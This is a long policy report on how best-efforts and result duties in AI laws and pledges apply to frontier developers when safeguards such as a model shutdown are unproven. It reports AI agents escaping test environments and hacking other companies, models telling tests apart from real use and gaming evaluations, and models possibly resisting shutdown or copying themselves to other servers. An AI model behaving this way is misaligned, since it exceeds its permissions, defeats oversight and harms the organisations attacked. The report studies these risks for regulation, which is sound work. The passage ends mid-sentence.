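# Best-efforts safety duties for AI developers when the required safeguard is unproven

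## What a best-efforts safety duty is, and when a safeguard is unproven

A best-efforts safety duty requires a company to try to achieve a safety result, but not to guarantee it. Statutes and contracts express this duty in terms such as "best efforts", "reasonable care", "the state of the art" and "as far as technically feasible". Under the opposite kind of duty, a duty of result, a company is in breach whenever it fails to achieve the stated result, however hard it tried.

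Lawmakers now have to choose between requiring a result and requiring effort from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Some of the protections lawmakers want to require do not exist yet, and there is no good evidence that others work. A law that requires the result may be impossible for any company to meet. If the law requires only effort, every company can comply from the first day, but a regulator may struggle to show that a company hasn't. People disagree about how much power over developers the softer duty gives.

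### Results and efforts

French law distinguishes a duty of result (*obligation de résultat*), such as a haulier's duty to deliver a crate, from a duty of means (*obligation de moyens*), such as a doctor's duty to treat a patient carefully, whether or not the patient is cured. Under the UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a model set of rules for cross-border deals, best efforts are those a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances. Only a handful of companies are of the same kind as a frontier developer, so the effort it owes depends largely on what its rivals usually do.

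The difference matters most after something has gone wrong. Under a duty of result, the regulator has to show little more than that the result wasn't achieved, though most legal systems allow a narrow excuse for events beyond anyone's control. Under a duty of effort, someone has to work out what the company should have done and whether it did so.

From the most demanding to the least, the usual wordings run roughly like this:

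1. A guarantee. This is a duty of result, and effort is no defence.
2. Best efforts. The company must pursue the result in earnest and at real cost to itself, though not to the point of ruin.
3. As far as technically feasible. The company must do what engineering allows. Expense is a weaker excuse than usual, but the duty stops where the technology stops.
4. State of the art. The company must match the best practice or technology available at the time.
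5. Reasonable care. The company must do what a careful developer would do, weighing the risk against the cost of the precaution.

Courts do not always distinguish between best efforts and other efforts clauses. In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), a dispute over a failed merger, the Delaware Court of Chancery observed that deal lawyers see a hierarchy among these clauses but found little support for it in case law.

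The order also changes when the safeguard does not exist. "As far as technically feasible" then requires almost nothing, because the safeguard is not feasible. A company meets the state of the art by doing no worse than its rivals, which don't have the safeguard either. "Best efforts" can still require the company to fund and staff research that might produce the safeguard.

### Three ways for a safeguard to be unproven

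What counts as effort depends on why the safeguard is unproven.

The required safeguard may not exist. For example, nobody has a general tool for remotely deleting copies of an AI model running on other people's computers. In that case, making an effort means doing research, and outsiders will find it hard to judge whether a developer spent enough on it or chose sensible projects.

A safeguard is also unproven if it exists but nobody has shown that it works. For example, a company may have installed an emergency stop across its data centres but never triggered it while the machines were busy. In this case, best efforts means triggering the stop, timing it and recording what failed. A regulator can check whether the company has done this without settling any scientific question.

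The most awkward case is a safeguard for which no valid test exists. A model might obey an order to stop in each of a thousand laboratory trials, but if it can tell that they are trials, the results reveal little about what it would do in an emergency, and more trials of the same kind would not help. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Without a valid test, neither the developer nor the regulator can prove whether the safeguard works.

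### What leverage consists of

Leverage is a regulator's power to change what a developer does. Its four parts are the standard, the evidence, the burden of proof and the remedy.

If an agency suspects that a developer could not stop its model in an emergency, it needs a standard to hold the developer to. A requirement to stop the model "within ten minutes" leaves far less to argue about than a requirement to stop it "reasonably promptly". The agency also needs evidence, such as the logs of past drills or the right to watch a new one, and most of that is on the developer's own machines. The burden of proof determines which side must prove its case and so loses when the evidence is unclear. Finally, the agency needs a remedy large enough to matter, such as a fine, an order to repair the system, or the power to halt the model until the developer does so.

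A best-efforts duty lowers the standard a developer must meet, but the rest of the law can stay strict. A statute could require only best efforts and still make the developer keep records, admit inspectors, prove its own diligence, and stop work if it can't. An absolute duty to achieve a result does little if nobody can observe the result, or if the fine costs less than compliance. When a safeguard is unproven, the burden of proof matters more than usual because the evidence is normally unclear.

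### The shutdown duty in California

All of these difficulties arise when a frontier developer has a duty to be able to stop its model promptly and completely. California politicians have argued over such a duty since 2024.

That year's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of certain powerful models to maintain the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The bill defined a full shutdown as ending the model's training and the operation of the model and its derivatives wherever the developer controlled them. This was a duty of result, but it did not cover copies outside the developer's control. For other precautions the bill required reasonable care, so it would have contained both sorts of duty. It would also have introduced outside safety audits and clearer legal liability for harm,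 according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Both houses of the legislature passed the bill despite fierce industry opposition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. In his veto message, which R Street Institute's *California’s AI contradiction* quotes, he asked for regulation grounded in "empirical evidence and science" and objected to strict standards for even the most basic functions of an AI system, regardless of the setting. Neither objection was about whether engineers could build a full shutdown. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but has no shutdown requirement.

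The idea came back in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' systems. On 18 September, Governor Newsom of California signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise, with national experts, on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of several changes to the law. One was a "kill switch" for frontier models. An independent verification organization, a type of outside checking body that a new state law provides for, would confirm the switch's efficacy on an ongoing basis. The order did not require any company to install anything. Whether engineers can build such a switch and whether it would help are separate questions, and the order covered both. Jason Goldman, one of the four outside experts, counted "whether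 a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance, in a statement accompanying *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

The agency met its deadline by publishing *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 16 November, and Newsom presented the 85-page plan in Washington two days later (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026). The plan's recommendations on shutdown are directed partly at developers and partly at the state.

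According to the official summary, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), developers would have to prepare verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that they would have to demonstrate that they can do it. Requiring a demonstration puts the burden of proof on developers, who fail if the evidence is unclear. If they merely needed to have the ability, they would fail only once someone showed that they lacked it.

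*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, gives the fullest description of the protocols. Under the protocols it describes, developers would work out with their cloud providers how to stop training runs, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. Independent technical bodies would test these arrangements periodically, partly to make sure that a model cannot resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

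The state would have an emergency power for cases in which the developer cannot or will not act. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report from the Anadolu news agency, officials could order a halt if they had strong evidence that a catastrophe was close, or that people were in real danger of losing control of the model. The developer would have to comply immediately, even while challenging the order in court or seeking a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate.

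None of this is law, and the California legislature would have to create the shutdown power. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority", and legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

The plan leaves some doubt about feasibility. Al Bayan reports an admission in the plan that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. The demand for periodic tests of whether a model can resist shutdown also assumes that such tests would be informative, and the evidence from Bengio and colleagues on that point is discouraging.

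### The duty in two versions

As a duty of result, the clause could read: *a frontier developer shall be able to stop every copy of its model within ten minutes of an order to do so.* As an effort duty: *a frontier developer shall use its best efforts to be able to stop every copy of its model within ten minutes of an order to do so.* (The ten minutes is only an illustration.)

How much the extra words weaken the duty depends on which part of the clause they apply to. At least one developer says it can already do part of what the clause describes. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure, including the runs that train and evaluate agents. The system halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop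 the models' output if Control Room itself goes down.

An inspector could check the thirty-five-second figure with a stopwatch, but it has two limits. First, it measures only the time after the decision, which may come late. Newsom's order describes AI agents that worked to hack other companies "in some instances undetected for months". Second, it covers only OpenAI's own research systems, not copies elsewhere, whether thieves took them or a model put them there.

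| What the clause asks for | Can anyone test it now? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Halt output on the developer's own research systems | Yes, with a timed drill | Little beyond cost and disruption |
| Stop a training run | Yes, with a timed drill | Little beyond cost and disruption |
| Cut off customers, and agents that run through cloud providers | Largely, if the providers take part | Coordination, and harm to users who depend on the model |
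| Notice in time that something is wrong | In part | A drill covers only the failures its designers thought of |
| Stop a model that works against the halt | Not reliably | The model may act differently when it recognises a test |
| Stop copies on servers the developer does not control | Only case by case | No general method exists |

A developer can meet the result version of the duty for the drills at the top of the table, so best-efforts wording there would give it a needless excuse. Lower down, the result version may have effects its drafters did not intend. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, lets anyone download and run it. Because the developer could not then stop every copy, it would break the duty on the day of release, and the clause would in effect ban open release. SB 1047 avoided this by counting only what the developer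 controlled, though TIME notes that critics still feared the bill would crush the open-source AI community. That limit meant the duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, where a runaway or stolen copy would be most dangerous.

A best-efforts clause has no such gap on paper, because it covers every copy, but it is less clear what the clause requires for copies the developer can't reach. Strong security against theft would surely count, and a plan with the large cloud companies to find and remove stray copies might too. Any effort beyond these would be research, and a regulator would have to judge whether that research was serious.

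### How well safeguards work in 2026

Shutdown is a fallback for when other protections fail, so its importance depends on how well those work. Many safeguards are improving, but current risk management techniques "remain fallible", according to the launch summary of the International AI Safety Report (2026). Some failures, such as "hallucinations" (false statements that models present as fact), have become rarer, but some models can now behave differently when being evaluated than in real use.

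Developers already act on unclear evidence. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies judged for themselves how much effort to make. In most places no law required otherwise, and most risk management of this kind was still voluntary when their report came out in February 2026.

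In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said more bluntly that advances in AI still outpace progress in managing the risks. He cited cyberattacks, where language models' ability to help hackers had grown much faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. The escapes from test environments later in the year are consistent with his view, but they don't show how often safeguards fail overall, because nobody has published a count of the attempts that the safeguards stopped.

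OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out several layers of safeguards: sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and further protections against misuse and misbehaviour after public release. Layers make sense when each one may fail, provided they do not all fail for the same reason. Developers would usually rely on monitoring to know when to order a shutdown, but the UK's AI institute has warned policymakers that monitoring is improving too slowly to keep pace with the models, according to a brief item on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news page.

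## What AI laws, codes and pledges ask of developers now

None of the main frontier AI laws requires a developer to be able to shut down its model. The closest rule is in the EU AI Act, which requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure in "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not in the general models those systems may run on. Only a few clauses in these laws require a developer to achieve a particular result with the model itself. Other clauses require the developer to make an effort, follow a safety plan it wrote itself, or disclose what it knows. Most of the laws combine these duties.

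### Rules that the developer writes for itself

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. The law requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage.

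The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the protections that follow, the security of unreleased model weights and the response to serious incidents. The legislature set no minimum for any of these subjects. The company chooses its own thresholds and protections, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules.

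The ten subjects include incident response and models that get around oversight, but not shutdown. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to halt any model within an hour of a serious alarm, while a rival with the same engineering and risks promises only to "explore" better ways of halting models. The first developer has something close to a duty of result, which the state can enforce, but the rival has promised almost nothing. A company that wants to limit its legal exposure therefore has a reason to promise less, although customers and the press may push it to promise more.

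A developer can also change the promises in its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either one.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is slightly more demanding. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" nearly the same ten subjects. A single vague sentence about incident response might pass in California but would be harder to defend in New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, keeps California's softer verb, "approaches", and does not require a framework until January 2028.

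### What developers must disclose

The reporting rules are stricter in form because they impose a duty of result, although the required result is a timely report rather than a safe model. California requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

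A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore probably not have to tell the state about a model that spent an hour openly ignoring an order to stop, if nobody was hurt.

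Large developers must also send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These confidential summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule". The developer chooses that schedule in California, but the regulator must agree to it in New York and Illinois. Because the duty covers only assessments the company has made, the state learns little from a company whose framework commits it to few of them.

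All three states forbid "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was both made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances".

This exception matters a lot when a safeguard is unproven. Suppose a developer announces that it can stop its model at any time, and the model later resists being stopped. The announcement was false, but whether it was unlawful depends on what the developer had done to check the claim. A court would therefore still judge the developer's effort, but only its effort to be accurate.

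In California, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers and covers missing or defective documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic information, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the clause sets no fine for them. It also doesn't let the state halt a model.

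New York has the same four grounds and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois uses the same figures, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Both states also bar large developers from operating a frontier model there until they file a disclosure statement. The statement covers little more than ownership, addresses and contacts, though the filing requirement resembles a licence.

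### European duties of effort

The EU's main safety duty, Article 55 of the AI Act, requires more than a description. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

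The meaning of "adequate" is open to dispute, and "mitigate" means only to reduce a risk, by an amount Article 55 does not specify. But a provider that described its risks perfectly and did nothing to reduce them would break Article 55. The same provider might comply with California's law if its framework promised only to describe them.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter write a framework that defines unacceptable levels of risk in advance, with a safety margin, and commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by those criteria. They also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that explains the judgement. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only this chapter.

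Under Article 55, providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and those that don't must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. As in California, the developer sets many of its own rules, but the EU also imposes a legal duty of effort, so a regulator can still object if the rules are too weak.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To do so, it must find that the provider infringed the Act "intentionally or negligently", so the company's conduct matters even where the duty itself sounds absolute. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This last power is the closest these laws come to a shutdown order, but it covers models on the EU market and may not help with one running only inside a developer's laboratory.

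Article 50, on AI-generated content, requires both a result and an effort. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must ensure that the output is marked in a machine-readable format and is detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".

The split suits a safeguard that only partly works. A provider can already label an image file, so it has little excuse for not marking the image at all. It is much harder to make a mark that survives when an image is cropped or a paragraph is reworded, and there the provider has to do only what is feasible. The drafters also softened the usual meaning of "technically feasible" by letting providers consider cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

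### Japan's duty to endeavour

Japanese statutes often contain a *doryoku gimu*, a duty to endeavour, which carries no penalty. Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI places such a duty on businesses that develop, provide or use AI. They must endeavour to make their operations more efficient and create new industries by actively using AI, and they must cooperate with government measures.

The law therefore requires the businesses to endeavour to use AI. It addresses safety through its basic principles, which call for transparency and other steps against misuse, and through government guidelines. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give advice, but a developer that ignored the advice would face no fine or other sanction under this law. A ministry may still have influence over companies that want its goodwill.

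### The White House Accord

The United States has no federal counterpart to the state laws. In August 2026 the leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary arrangement for government review of frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the terms were not public.

The companies made their next pledge publicly on 29 September, when President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

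The Accord has four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

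Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a commitment to "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is stronger wording than anything in SB 53. Read literally, it is a duty of result, which a company would breach the first time one of its models did this, whatever precautions it had taken.

Nobody can enforce the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". It creates no legal requirement, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge, as an analysis in the National Law Review points out. It also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test and whether anyone outside the company will see the findings.

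The signatories have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, the White House said after meeting them on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the same day they are to announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review compliance, so this part of the voluntary pledge requires only an effort.

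The dates do make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. A developer that falsely claimed to have these controls could also break SB 53's rule on misleading statements, though California would then be enforcing that rule rather than the Accord itself.

The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Congress has not done so. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations.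 The bill has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

A federal statute could also weaken the state duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

| Instrument | Key words | Type of duty | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
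| California SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with" a framework | Own framework; disclosure | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Describe "in detail" how the company "handles" risks | Own framework; disclosure | Attorney General; a state office handles reports and filings | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, framework from 2028 | Describe how the company "approaches" risks | Own framework; disclosure; outside audit | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
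| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | Effort; disclosure | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | Own framework; disclosure | AI Office, by way of Article 55 | None of its own |
| EU AI Act, Article 50, on marking | "as far as this is technically feasible" | Result for the mark; effort for its quality | National authorities; the AI Office if one company makes both model and system | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
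| Japan's AI promotion law | Must endeavour | Effort | Nobody; the government can investigate and advise | None |
| White House Accord | "ensure that their models do not hack" | Result in its wording, but only a pledge | Nobody | None |

### How the American duties became softer

Early drafts of SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that also contained the shutdown clause, used much firmer language. They required developers to have a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophic harm and to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

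California legislators amended *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) ten times between March and August, according to its version history. In August they replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". They also dropped the threat of perjury and a planned new regulator, and limited most civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Critics had argued that nobody could give meaningful assurances about a technology whose risks were so poorly understood. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, defended the new wording as a standard that courts had long applied. Anthropic had pressed for less enforcement before harm occurs and more deterrence after it. After the amendments, its chief executive wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

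Governor Newsom vetoed it anyway. Besides the objections about evidence and context, he complained that the bill ignored smaller developers, according to CIO Dive. That complaint can't explain SB 53, which came later, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies above the revenue threshold. In the bill's findings, the legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

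The lack of evidence better explains why California's SB 53 relies on transparency. While considering the bill, the State Assembly quoted the first International AI Safety Report, which warned that early precautions "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Legislators chose to gather evidence first. A later Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and its approach as "very light-touch", with transparency as the means of ensuring safety. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) called the law's provisions "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust while innovation continued.

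Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law kept the duty of reasonable care. In its place, both have only a remark in their opening findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". Neither state can fine a company for ignoring this remark, because findings state the legislature's reasons and impose no duties.

The maximum penalty also fell. SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Because the bill covered new models only if that computing power cost more than $100 million, the cap for them would have been above $10 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its framework or makes a false statement before anyone has been harmed.

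New York's legislature went further than California's, then retreated in much the same way. The RAISE Act, as it passed in June 2025, required large developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk of critical harm and forbade them to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create such a risk. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

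Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced the original article with a version of SB 53. They removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

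Her objection has some force, because without a valid test for the risk, a court would have had to decide what level was "unreasonable", and a developer could not have known the answer before release. But the legislature could have made the ban more specific instead of removing it, for example by naming the tests a model must pass. The amended Act is quite specific about reports and deadlines, but a company that follows a lenient framework and honestly reports that its model is dangerous can still release it.

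New York kept some of the original bill's strictness, including the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements. The final law dropped the third-party audits included in earlier drafts. Illinois has since adopted such audits, and from 2028 large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year.

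## The view that best-efforts duties give regulators little leverage

The strongest case that best-efforts duties give a regulator little leverage over a developer whose safeguards are unproven combines two complaints. Safety advocates, who want stricter AI laws, complain that a developer can comply while doing very little, especially if it writes the duty itself. The other complaint comes from industry groups, who want looser laws and say a developer can't tell what counts as compliance.

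### Plans that developers write and rewrite

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, makes the advocates' case most clearly. ARI welcomes California's SB 53 as a first step towards transparency but objects that developers can write and rewrite their own rules. A large developer could state, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. Even a company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

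ARI also doubts that the state would notice a broken promise. Without a systematic check on compliance, the Attorney General has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion, so ARI expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raises a related worry about a federal bill. The bill would let the government halt a deployment, but the developer would first decide, by its own cost-benefit analysis, whether to release a high-risk model.

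Developers' actions since then give ARI some support. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, separate from its older, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher writes that the framework is much thinner than the policy and attaches no binding protections to its risk tiers. In February 2026, Anthropic also rewrote the voluntary policy, dropping its pledge to pause development if it couldn't implement the required safeguards. The pledge was only in the voluntary policy, so SB 53 gave California no obvious way to enforce it.

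The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine developers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The index describes the published frameworks as having "weak teeth", partly because few of their thresholds are numerical. The grades are matters of opinion, but anyone can check the changes to a pledge by comparing its old and new wording.

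Even a numerical threshold leaves room for argument when the company interprets it. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, saying the limit did not apply to coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force. Now that it is, the state could at least sue over such a departure if the promise were in the framework the law requires.

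### The objection from vagueness

ARI does not think every duty of effort is weak. It praised the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 for requiring reasonable safeguards, which would have given the public some recourse against a careless company. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, attacked the same requirement in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), complaining that the bill demanded safeguards "without any criteria for what an appropriate safeguard is".

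In *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze*, published by CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project, IT law professor Martin Ebers argues that the risks of a general-purpose model depend on what other people later do with it, so they are speculative at release and nobody can measure them. A developer would therefore learn what the duty meant only when the state enforced it. Ebers would accept some baseline duties, such as adversarial testing and prompt filters, where a company can tell whether it has complied.

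A company can't adjust its conduct to a standard it can't interpret, so a vague duty may give regulators little influence over it, although CCIA fears that regulators would have too much power. The company may spend heavily on paperwork, keep its model out of the state, or carry on as before and hope that is enough. Vagueness can also hurt the regulator in court. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court refused to enforce an order to maintain "reasonable" data security.

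The industry has not been consistent about what it wants instead. CCIA (2025) asked in June for "clear, workable rules". A coalition letter from the same year, R Street's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, objects both to a "potentially unmanageable liability standard" and to "fixed documentation criteria" that technical progress might make obsolete. Rejecting both broad standards and fixed criteria rules out most ways of writing a duty.

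The objection is still serious where a safeguard is unproven. Courts can usually decide what is "reasonable" by looking at what careful companies do and what has worked before, but there is very little established practice or past success in stopping a model that resists shutdown.

### Why a developer might leave a safeguard unproven

If a regulator suspects that a developer has not used its best efforts to be able to shut down its model, it has to rely on the developer's own account of how many engineers worked on the problem, which designs were rejected and how the drills went. The Future of Life Institute, which surveyed the companies as well as reading their publications, admits that it could not independently verify their claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. A regulator without powers of inspection is not much better placed to check such claims.

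A regulator may not receive a report at all. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI itself announced the attack, but California said that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Comparing the developer with its rivals won't help the regulator if none of them has the safeguard either. Some safety frameworks make this worse by letting a company relax its own rules when competitors are less strict, which reviewers for the Future of Life Institute say encourages a race to the bottom. Legislators also tend to follow common practice. The state bills that have become law are modest and mirror what the industry already does, according to the think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

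Common practice can also improve. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's revised policy commits it to match a rival's more effective protections if it can do so at similar cost. But some company still has to adopt better protections first, and the law may discourage it from doing so.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test a promising design for shutting down a resistant model. If the test succeeds, the safeguard becomes feasible and the developer may have to install it, which can be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If the test fails, it leaves a record of a weakness that a regulator could later use. Without a test, the developer keeps its excuse for not installing the safeguard, so a developer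 that cared only about its legal position would leave the design untested.

This incentive is strongest under the standards "as far as technically feasible" and "state of the art". Under a best-efforts clause, a developer could breach its duty by refusing to run an affordable test, though the regulator would have to find out about the refusal.

There is no documented case of a frontier developer suppressing a safeguard test for this reason, but one dispute comes close. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under the company's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long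 periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test for. On that reading, the safeguards could stay off for as long as nobody had a good test. Two outside critics found the wording clear. Gallagher calls OpenAI's response evasion but offers no evidence that the company delayed developing a test.

Anthropic's experience suggests that stricter promises can produce a similar temptation. Its old policy required strong safeguards or a pause once a model crossed certain capability thresholds. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, as saying this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe the pressure led the company to make unreasonable judgements.

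Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But even an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high, which left room for judgement. A strict duty triggered by a model's capabilities gives a company a reason to avoid learning that a safeguard is needed, just as a lenient duty gives it a reason to avoid learning that the safeguard works.

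### How large a fine would have to be

A company that decides purely on money compares what it gains by breaking a rule with the penalty it can expect. If *G* is the gain, *F* the fine and *p* the chance of having to pay it, the fine deters only when

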